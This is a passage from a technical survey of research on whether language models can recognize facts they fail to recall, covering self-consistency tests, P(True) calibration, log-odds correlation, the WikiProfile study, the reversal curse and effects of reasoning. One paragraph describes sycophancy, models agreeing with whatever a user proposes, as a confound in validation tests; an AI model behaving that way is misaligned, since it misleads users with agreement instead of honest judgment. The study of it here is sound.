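In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They dropped questions of pure factual recall, such as which tribe Crazy Horse led, so the results are evidence about consistency in general rather than about stored facts.

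In one test, a model writes an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. Across all ten models, the two steps agreed 94% of the time, or 0.89 after correction for chance. Corrected agreement fell to 0.67 when the models had to write an invalid example and then judge it. It was 0.40 when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer it. It was lowest, at −0.08, when they had to give a correct answer but leave out a key step of the reasoning. They then judged the reasoning incomplete only 46% of the time.

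In most of the yes/no tests, the consistent reply is "yes" even for invalid examples, because the question is whether the example is invalid. A model that always says "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on them, even after chance correction. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated a tendency to say "yes" from real consistency. But the models did not say "yes" to everything, since Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its own invalid examples.

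Some disagreement between a model's answer and its later judgment of that answer is noise. When the researchers ran 200 of the tests five times each, an average of 92% of a test's runs matched its most common result. It makes sense to measure this variation before treating a single rejected answer as a contradiction.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also checked whether consistent models are more reliable, using medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for accuracy on medical exam questions. But within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it, and the comparison between models included at most ten models. The results are good evidence that consistency does not guarantee reliability, but only weak evidence that making a given model more consistent would make it less reliable.

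### The probability that an answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and one of its own answers, then asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability that the model gives to "(A) True", called *P(True)*, shows how close the decision was, which a yes/no verdict doesn't.

P(True) is well calibrated if it matches how often answers are correct, so about 70% of answers with a P(True) of 0.7 are right. The study's largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated on answer options from existing benchmarks, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. For the model's own answers, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration but did less to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

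Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers often lie near the boundary between what it would accept and reject. In line with this, models of every size could more easily judge answers written by smaller models.

The validator did better on short answers when it was first shown five of the model's attempts. For the third US president, these might be James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington. When the validator then judges one of them, such as Monroe, it can compare that answer with the alternatives, including how often each came up. This helps catch errors, but it is a less independent test of recognition because the validator depends partly on what the generator produced.

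Researchers use the *AUROC* to measure how well P(True) separates right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, calculated it for five small open models judging their own multiple-choice answers. On ARC's school science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 for Qwen-7B, compared with 0.555 for a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363 for TinyLlama, so the model's wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones. An answer's total log-probability often separated right from wrong answers better than P(True) on TruthfulQA, and it doesn't require asking the model a second question.

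### Comparing scores over all candidates

A test that uses only the model's own answers says nothing about the answers it considered less likely. This matters when a model grades other people's work, because it has to judge answers that it would never have given. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare generator and validator scores over many candidates, right and wrong. They use *log-odds*, which put both probabilities on an unlimited scale:

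generator log-odds = log [p / (1 − p)]

validator log-odds = log [P(Yes) / P(No)]

Here *p* is the probability that the generator gives to the first token of the candidate. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The scores don't have to match. A candidate can have generator log-odds of −6.9 (*p* = 0.001) and validator log-odds of 2.2 (a 0.9 probability of being accepted), and the model is still consistent as long as candidates with lower validator scores also have lower generator scores.

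Two examples from the small model Gemma-2-2B show how the scores can disagree. The model prefers "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but it gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of", and the pair ranks 554th among all the examples by generator score. With olives, "fruit" is the model's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but it answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Checking only whether the model accepts its top answer would reveal the disagreement about olives but miss the one about poodles.

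The correlation between the model's two scores was 0.76 across all the category examples, partly because both scores were higher for correct candidates than for incorrect ones. The correlation was 0.55 among the correct candidates alone and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. It was 0.19 on trivia questions, where the researchers used only correct answers.

A model can have a low acceptance rate but a high correlation, or the reverse. Llama-3.2-3B accepted only 5% of its own top answers in the category task, but its correlation was 0.79. Gemma-2-2B accepted 81% of its own trivia answers, with a correlation of 0.19. One reason is that adding the same amount to every validator score leaves the correlation unchanged, so a model with a strong bias toward "no" can still rank the candidates well. The two measures also use different candidates, since the acceptance rate covers only answers the model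 generated and the correlation covers a fixed list.

### Correcting for rare answers

A low generator score doesn't always mean that the model would reject the answer. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but most people would say "heart attack". A good validator should accept both with high confidence, but a generator can't give both a probability near 1 because its probabilities must add up to 1. The low score for "mammal" may have a similar cause, since "dog" is a more natural way to complete the sentence about poodles.

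Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive a correction for this. They imagine an ideal agent that is unsure which answers are valid. When asked for a correct answer, it only gives answers that it considers valid, and when asked for an incorrect one, it only gives answers that it considers invalid. Let *V* be the probability that the agent considers an answer valid, *G* the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and *G′* the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. Then

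G = V × (average chance of choosing the answer when it seems valid)

G′ = (1 − V) × (average chance of choosing it when it seems invalid)

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r

where *r* is the second average divided by the first. If a rare word is equally rare in both situations, *r* is 1 and the word's frequency cancels out. The corrected generator score is then log *G* − log *G′*.

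Suppose a model has to name a noble gas. Oganesson is a valid but rarely mentioned answer, and hydrogen is a common wrong one. With these invented probabilities, the correction changes their order:

| Answer | G | G′ | G / G′ | Implied V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | 0.004 | 100 | 99% |
| Hydrogen | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Oganesson | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 100 | 99% |

The model assigns hydrogen five times the raw probability of oganesson. After the correction, oganesson scores as high as helium because the model almost never gives it as a wrong answer.

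The 2026 paper also tests a correction that takes less compute, which subtracts the answer's log-probability when no question is given. On category membership, the correlation for Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.32 to 0.48 with the full correction and to 0.50 with the no-question correction, so part of the apparent inconsistency came from word frequency. On programming problems, the full correction raised the correlation for Gemma-4-31B from 0.34 to 0.39, but the no-question correction lowered it to 0.22. This result contradicts the paper's statement that both corrections help on every task.

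Nobody can observe *r* directly, and assuming it is close to 1 looks doubtful for facts with a single answer. If Canberra is valid, it is the only valid answer, so the ideal agent always gives it, and *G* should equal *V*. Suppose both are 0.6, and that when the agent considers Canberra wrong and has to give a wrong answer, it names Canberra 10% of the time. Then *G′* is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and *G*/*G′* is 15. Setting *r* to 1 then implies that the agent is 94% sure of Canberra, when it is only 60% sure. The correction is therefore better suited to questions with many valid answers or many ways to write the same answer.

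The measured *G′* may also be unreliable, because language models get much less training in giving wrong answers on request than in giving right ones. If a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, an examiner has to estimate them by sampling, and an answer with a probability of 0.002 would turn up only about twice in 1,000 samples.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the question that the examiner wants to answer:

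| Question | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contradict itself? | Share of its own answers that it accepts, along with how often it rejects alternatives | No answer key |
| Can its verdicts catch its own errors? | Accuracy of the verdicts, or the AUROC of P(True) | An answer key |
| Do its judgments of many candidates match what it would generate? | Correlation of log-odds, with a frequency correction if there are many valid answers | Token probabilities |
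| Does it recognize facts it can't recall? | Recall and recognition, each scored against the truth | Matched items and an answer key |

Prompt wording can change all of these results. In Phalod's study, rewording the request to make the model audit the answer raised the AUROC of Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620. The average log-probability of the answer scored 0.611, so asking for a verdict did worse than not asking under the first wording and better under the second. In *RankAlign*, the correlation for Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.76 to 0.54 with more elaborate prompts, one of which asked what the model believed "deep down in your bones". As with matched items, it helps to repeat the test in several neutral wordings.

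Yes-bias makes a model accept a larger share of its own answers, and it can lower both the accuracy and the balanced accuracy of the model's verdicts. It doesn't change the AUROC or the correlation if it adds the same amount to every validator log-odds score. The direction of the bias also needs checking, since Llama-3.2-3B rejected nearly all of its own category answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting a question in yes/no form significantly changes models' answers in English, German and Polish.

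The examiner can control for yes-bias by pairing the model's own answer with a plausible alternative, as matched items pair a true statement with a false one, and requiring the model to accept its own answer and reject the alternative. This works only for questions with a single correct answer. If the question asks for a noble gas, a model that answers "helium" should accept "neon" as well.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever a user proposes, can also make a model look consistent, because the validator receives the model's own answer in a message from the user. An examiner can check for this by presenting the same answer as the user's belief, as a stranger's guess and with no source. If the model accepts "Sydney" only when it is presented as the user's belief, its acceptance is better evidence of sycophancy than of what the model has stored. Asking the model to choose between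 two answers avoids this problem as long as the user favors neither, but it can't show whether the model would reject both.

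## How often current models recognize facts they cannot recall

Two 2026 studies tested recent models on large sets of matched questions. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about facts from Wikipedia, and Davidson and colleagues asked six models about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Both report large gaps, but Calderon and colleagues' main result compares two kinds of recall rather than recognition with recall, and the average gap in Davidson and colleagues' study almost disappears after correction for chance.

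### Encoded and known facts in WikiProfile

The WikiProfile test has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The questions take these forms:

| Test | What the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
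| Question in context | The same opening, then a question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question, in two wordings | Only the question about who the bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Only a question about which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice | Each of the four direct and reverse questions, with four options | The same as for the open question |

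A model passes a test if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It has *encoded* a fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the article's opening, with reasoning turned off. It *knows* the fact if it passes all four open questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the open questions with and without reasoning, then sorted each model's facts into five profiles. These are the percentages for six of the models:

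| Model | Encoded, known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma3-27b | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
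| Gemma3-1b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encodes 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro encodes 98%. Without reasoning, 34% of all facts are encoded but not known for GPT-5, and 26% for Gemini-3-Pro. With reasoning, these shares fall to 12% and 11%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models have stored nearly all of these facts and that most of their errors are recall failures.

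They also argue that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them, because encoded facts that the model fails to recall make up a larger share of all facts tested in Gemma3-27b than in Gemma3-1b. But Gemma3-1b encodes so few facts that it has few to fail to recall. Larger models in this family were also much better at recall. Without reasoning, Gemma3-1b recalls 6% of the facts it encodes, compared with 47% for Gemma3-27b.

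### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Both encoding tests require the model to produce the answer, so the table compares recall with a long cue to recall without one, much like Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment with category names. None of the percentages measure recognition, so the 26–34% figure is not a gap between recognition and recall.

The definitions also create part of the difference. Suppose the article's opening didn't help at all, and a model passed each of the six tests with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of two tests for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and all of the other four for 0.9⁴ = 66%, a gap of 33 points even though the tests are equally difficult.

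This example exaggerates the effect because real results are not independent, and a model that passes one wording will usually pass the other. GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only about 65%. The direct questions are the fairer comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding tests. By that measure, GPT-5 fails to recall about 17% of its encoded facts, half of the 35% it fails to recall under the full definition.

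Even the 17% comes from comparing passing either of two tests with passing both of two. The cleanest comparison would be between the question with the article's opening and the same question without it, because the two are almost perfectly matched.

Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is stored, while real knowledge should survive rewording and reversal. Both points are reasonable, but under these definitions a fact can count as a recall failure even when the model answers three of the four open questions correctly.

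Their robustness checks mostly address other concerns. The overall pattern held when they required 99% of answers to be correct instead of half, but they applied the stricter threshold to both encoding and knowing and kept the one-of-two and all-of-four rules. A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. The researchers also reviewed the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found only three errors, so bad questions probably explain little of the gap.

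A model might also guess the answer from the article's opening. To prevent this, the researchers had a model reject answers that the preceding text gives away, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. Only 36% of the candidate answers passed the final checks. Gemma3-1b's low score also suggests that the text doesn't simply reveal the answers. But a stronger model knows more about Scottish musicians and can make better guesses, so this doesn't rule out guessing by GPT-5. A better control would use articles about events after a model's training data ends, because the model could complete those correctly only by guessing.

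The best models have therefore probably stored most of these facts, but 95–98% may be somewhat too high. All these facts come from Wikipedia, which AI companies tend to favor as training data, so the share could be much lower for facts from other sources.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it knew 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without reasoning. The difference is 5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, which the researchers take as evidence that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

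Encoding failures are 11 times as common for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while recall failures are only 2.4 times as common (36.7% against 15.4%). Encoding scores are near 100%, so they can't differ by many percentage points, and these results therefore don't show that rarity harms recall more than storage. Most of Gemini-3-Pro's errors on rare facts are still recall failures. It fails to encode 5.5% of these facts, and it encodes but doesn't directly know another 35%.

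### Reverse questions

Berglund and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that give B and ask for A, a failure they named the *reversal curse*. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on open reverse questions than on open direct ones. In multiple choice, which tests recognition, nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both.

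The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. So there is good evidence that reversing a question hurts recall more than recognition, and Calderon and colleagues call the reversal curse "a recall problem" in an August 2026 summary.

They also argue that a model which recognizes the reverse answer must have stored the connection in both directions, but it may have stored only the forward one, because the options let it turn a reverse question into a direct one. Suppose a model can get from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson but not from Paterson to the band. It fails the open reverse question because it has only Paterson's name to start from. In multiple choice, it sees "Love and Money" among the options, recalls that band's bassist and finds that he matches the question.

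The options also make this question easier because one distractor is Friends Again. The question asks for a band formed by that band's former members, so Friends Again can't be the answer.

Answers to the open reverse questions are better evidence of a reverse connection than multiple-choice answers are. GPT-5 passes both open questions for 74% of the facts it encodes, so it can usually recall facts in that direction. For the rest, correct multiple-choice answers can't show whether the reverse connection is missing or only hard to use.

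### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap depends on how much a model has read about a fact. They couldn't see the training data of GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3, so they used topic and date as stand-ins. Journalists write a lot about the closing value of the S&P 500 stock index, less about the score of any one basketball game, and very little about old lottery draws. There is also more online text about recent years than about 2002, when the data begin.

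For each year up to 2024, the researchers sampled 100 index values, 50 National Basketball Association (NBA) scores and 40 Mega Millions lottery draws. They asked an open question about each, then asked the model to judge the true value and a false one. The false index values were within 2% of the true ones, and the false basketball scores were off by 1 to 10 points. A model with only partial knowledge will have trouble telling such close values apart, although one that knows only who won a game could still reject a false score that changes the winner.

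The paper describes three regimes. With very little coverage, a model can neither recall nor verify a fact. With more, it can verify the fact but not recall it, and with ample coverage it can do both. Older events mostly fell into the first two regimes and recent ones into the third. Index values reached the third regime earliest, and lottery numbers didn't fully reach it for any year.

Averaged over the three topics, however, there is almost no gap left after correction for chance. Verification here is balanced accuracy, so guessing earns 50%:

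| Model | Recall | Verification | Raw gap | Chance-corrected verification | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 66% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 64% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 34% | −2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 46% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 26% | −4 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −22% | −22 |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in the smaller models, which companies train to imitate larger ones (distillation). But the corrected gap doesn't widen. A raw gap tends to widen as models know less, because a model that knew nothing would have a raw gap of 50 points.

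An average over all years can hide a gap for some of these facts, because it mixes the middle regime with facts that a model has either mastered or never learned. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4's gap was still 18 points after correction.

Refusals complicate the comparison too. GPT 5.4 nano refused most open questions about less covered topics, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often refused to give old lottery numbers, but no model refused to judge a proposed value. Some verdicts also did not rely on knowledge of the fact. One Gemini model accepted the numbers proposed for a 2002 lottery draw because it reasoned that statements in such prompts usually match the historical record.

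Song and colleagues had earlier found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those facts were in the third regime, where a model can both recognize and recall a fact. This explanation holds only if Qwen-2 answered most of the questions correctly, because a model that has learned too little to do either can also have no gap.

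### Using verification to settle a dispute

Davidson and colleagues' 70% estimate for settling a dispute over a 2013 NBA score comes from GPT 5.4's rates for that period: 50% recall, 80% acceptance of true scores and 88% rejection of false ones. Suppose Alice has the right score and Bob has a wrong one. If each asks the model to check their own score, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
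|---|---|---|
| It accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| It accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| It accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| It accepts neither | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two verdicts are independent, but they probably aren't, because a model that can recall the score will tend to judge both proposals correctly. If GPT 5.4 always judged both correctly for the half of the games it can recall, and its verdicts were independent for the rest, Alice would win 73% of the time and Bob 5%.

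The assumption does not affect Alice's lead. Her chance of winning is 80% minus the chance that the model accepts both scores, and Bob's is 12% minus the same amount, so she leads by 68 percentage points however the verdicts are related. Her chance must be between 68% and 80%, and Bob's between 0% and 12%.

Asking the open question is more useful than flipping a coin, the comparison Davidson and colleagues make. When GPT 5.4 gets the score wrong, it will rarely give the exact score Bob proposed, so the open question supports Alice half the time, almost never supports Bob, and otherwise leaves the dispute unsettled. Verification raises Alice's chance of being supported from 50% to about 70%, but it sometimes favors Bob.

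### Whether reasoning closes the gap

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps recall. In WikiProfile, reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know. In the experiments on prices, scores and lottery numbers, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium left GPT 5.4's recall at 45% and moved Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 65% to 64%. The raw gap between recognition and recall grew slightly for both models.

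Much of the conflict comes from different baselines. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Davidson and colleagues compared some reasoning with more. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made both comparisons. Across 14 models, longer reasoning usually brought little or no improvement in recall. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. But turning reasoning on often helped. These are their results on OpenAI's SimpleQA test:

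| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Correct among attempted, off | Correct among attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 45% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 still did a little reasoning in the "off" setting. With reasoning on, its recall clearly improved, since it attempted more questions and got a larger share of them right. Gemini's gain may come mostly from attempting more questions (70% with reasoning and 42% without). Zhao and colleagues suggest that modest reasoning may be enough to retrieve a fact that a model has encoded, but that no amount will produce one it hasn't. Qwen's results fit this explanation if it never learned most of these facts.

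In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions that don't seem to require it. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the extra computation must have helped. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

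Gekhman and colleagues then extracted the related facts from the model's original reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. With reasoning off, the model did better when the prompt included these facts than when it included meaningless text of similar length. For example, Gemini got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but named him correctly when given a list of the first nine.

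Such related facts are easy to find for a band or a king, but it's hard to think of any that would lead a model to the exact score of a basketball game or a set of lottery numbers. The extra computation could still help GPT 5.4 recall more scores with low reasoning effort than with none. Testing it with reasoning off would show how much of the disagreement comes from the baseline and how much from the facts.

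Recalling related facts can also lower accuracy when some of those facts are false. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini's final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

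The 40–65% recovery rate is probably a little high. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known if the model knows it either with or without reasoning, so facts that the model loses when it reasons don't reduce the total. Some borderline facts would also pass on a second run without reasoning. But this counting rule and more varied guesses explain only part of the improvement. In most of the models trained to reason, reasoning also increased the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time. The Gemma models, which were instead prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one of eight answers right but became less consistent.

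Reasoning recovered under 20% of the facts that models had not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps them recall stored facts. It helped most where recall without reasoning was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and for GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

Some of this recovery may depend on recognition. Gekhman and colleagues found that the models often list candidate answers while reasoning, which makes an open question partly a test of recognition. The recognition-recall gap could therefore shrink even if direct recall does not improve.

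How a model reasons may affect its recall more than how long it reasons. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions and found that, by default, they don't reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. It also reports that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the size of the gap may have changed. Older results are an even less reliable guide to current models. For example, the very large gap that Zhong and colleagues found for authors of academic papers was in GPT-4o.

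*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests recall in 32 models, including the recent Kimi-K3, with 1,094 questions about obscure facts, each with several correct answers. The three strongest models gave at least one correct answer to all but 2.2–2.7% of the questions. Giving every correct answer was much harder. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 5.5% of the questions on average, and the best open model with more than a trillion did so for 52.4%. Extra reasoning helped some leading models considerably.

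As in WikiProfile, the same model can score nearly perfectly when one success is enough but much lower when it has to succeed every time. These questions don't test recognition, so we can't tell from them whether the strongest models would have accepted the answers they left out.

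## Facts a model states but then rejects

A model that states a fact correctly can still fail a recognition test on it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples from GPT-3.5. The model correctly gave the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida's birth date as July 29, 1957, but answered yes when asked whether it was July 27, 1957. It also correctly named Washington as John F. Kennedy Jr.'s birthplace, then agreed that it was Boston in a reply that also mentioned the Washington hospital.

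GPT-3.5 accepted a false statement in both cases. A model can also reject the true statement, or choose a distractor over the answer it gave to the open question. The scoring rule determines which of these failures count toward the reverse gap. GPT-3.5 fails on both facts if verification requires a model to accept the true statement and reject a false one, but it might pass if the test contains only true statements.

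### What the first studies measured

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) popularized the idea that models generate better than they judge. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference. The models wrote their own answers, which crowdworkers judged, and also picked the correct answer from a set of candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than they did at picking the correct one. Both models did so on 7.

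That result compares models with people, so it doesn't establish a reverse gap. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 85% of the time and picks correctly 90% of the time, while people score 80% and 95%. The model fits the paradox even though it picks better than it writes. This happened in the study's image tests, where models picked correct images more often than the image generator produced them, but West and colleagues still counted the tests as support because people picked better than the models. Most of the language datasets supply a text or test common sense, so they are also weak evidence about stored facts.

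Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, tested facts more directly. In December 2023, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 answer 905 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Each model then judged other models' answers without an answer key. These are the verdicts on questions that the judging model had itself answered correctly:

| Judge | Correct answers it rejected | Wrong answers it accepted |
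|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 356 of 1,658 (21%) | 118 of 578 (20%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 228 of 1,589 (14%) | 221 of 323 (68%) |
| PaLM-2 | 150 of 1,600 (9%) | 262 of 313 (84%) |

The best early evidence of a reverse gap for facts is that GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of the correct answers to questions it could answer. But these rejections may have had little to do with whether it knew the facts. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers to questions it had solved and 78% (35 of 45) of correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If its verdicts had depended mainly on whether it could recall the fact, the first figure should have been clearly higher, although 45 answers is a small sample. The form of the replies may have mattered more. The weakest model, Vicuna-13b, often added new questions after its answer, and the judges labeled such replies inconsistently.

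Oh and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did not mark about 7.7% of its own answers as correct, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for PaLM-2. These percentages probably include answers that really were wrong. GPT-3.5's 18% includes 141 verdicts of "I don't know", which is more than 18% of the roughly 715 questions it got right (129). The numbers fit if the 18% refers to all 905 answers, right or wrong. GPT-4 answered 12% of the questions incorrectly, so most of the answers it did not mark as correct could have been wrong.

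Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoided the problem of unequal guessing. They sampled several answers from a model, scored one at random as its generation result, then asked the model to pick the best of the same answers. A model that picks blindly gets the same average score on both tasks. Across 14 models and four tasks, picking was significantly better in only 2 of 56 comparisons. Here are some of the TriviaQA results:

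| Model | Random answer | Picked answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 58.8% | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Having models pick from their own sampled answers lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by an average of 1 point, but without LLaMA-2 7B the average was a gain of 0.2 points. Picking therefore brought little or no benefit, and only LLaMA-2 7B, the smallest LLaMA-2 model, did much worse with it. The possible difference was also limited, because picking can affect accuracy only when the samples include both right and wrong answers. If every sampled answer for Australia's capital is "Sydney", for example, the model can't pick Canberra.

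Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama 65B write lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, and then answer questions to check the items. When it answered each question in a separate prompt, 22% of the items in its final lists were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. When one prompt contained both the draft and the checks, 15% were correct with either type of question. The 55 final lists had about two items each, so the 3-point advantage for open questions amounts to three or four items. The Kishida example is clearer, but it is only one example.

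### Evidence from newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models still sometimes reject what they can produce. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own mathematical solutions. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models averaged about 87.5% on true/false questions and 94.5% on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, even though true/false answers are easier to guess. The two formats used different questions and both test recognition, but the result suggests that judging a single statement can be hard even for recent models.

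Davidson and colleagues report that frontier models are still biased when verifying well-covered facts, even though they can usually recall them. The paired results in *LongAudioSpan* also include some cases where a model states an answer but rejects it, though fewer than cases of the opposite kind.

The reversal therefore persists for some items, but there is no good evidence that current models are generally worse at recognizing facts than at recalling them. GPT 5.4 nano's corrected gap of −22 points in Davidson and colleagues' study is not a counterexample, because its recall was 0% and it had no recalled facts to reject. Repeating the trivia test by Oh and colleagues would be the most direct check, but none of these newer studies does so.

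### Bias toward "yes" or "no"

A model with a high threshold for saying "yes" will reject many true statements, including ones it would generate. Models differ in which answer they favor. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* found a tendency to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others toward "no". It suggests that calibration can often remove such a bias.

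Whether a model accepts a correct answer can depend heavily on its threshold for saying "yes". Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small model, gave "yes" more probability than "no" for only 63.7% of correct trivia answers. After training on correct answers paired with "yes", it did so for 99.9%, but the correlation between its scores for generating answers and for validating them hardly changed (0.19 before and 0.18 after). The training probably just made the model more likely to say "yes". It included no wrong answers, so the model might have accepted those too.

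Adding false statements and calculating d′ tests this explanation, because d′ separates discrimination from the threshold. Varying the answer word also helps. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes/no reply combines a verdict, a preference for a word and a preference for whichever option comes first. The study varied each of these separately in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or its position. Its questions were moral dilemmas, but the same method works for facts. An examiner can ask whether "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is correct and, in a separate conversation, whether it is mistaken, listing "yes" first in half of the trials. A model that replies "no" to both questions is biased toward the word "no".

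### The extra work of making a judgment

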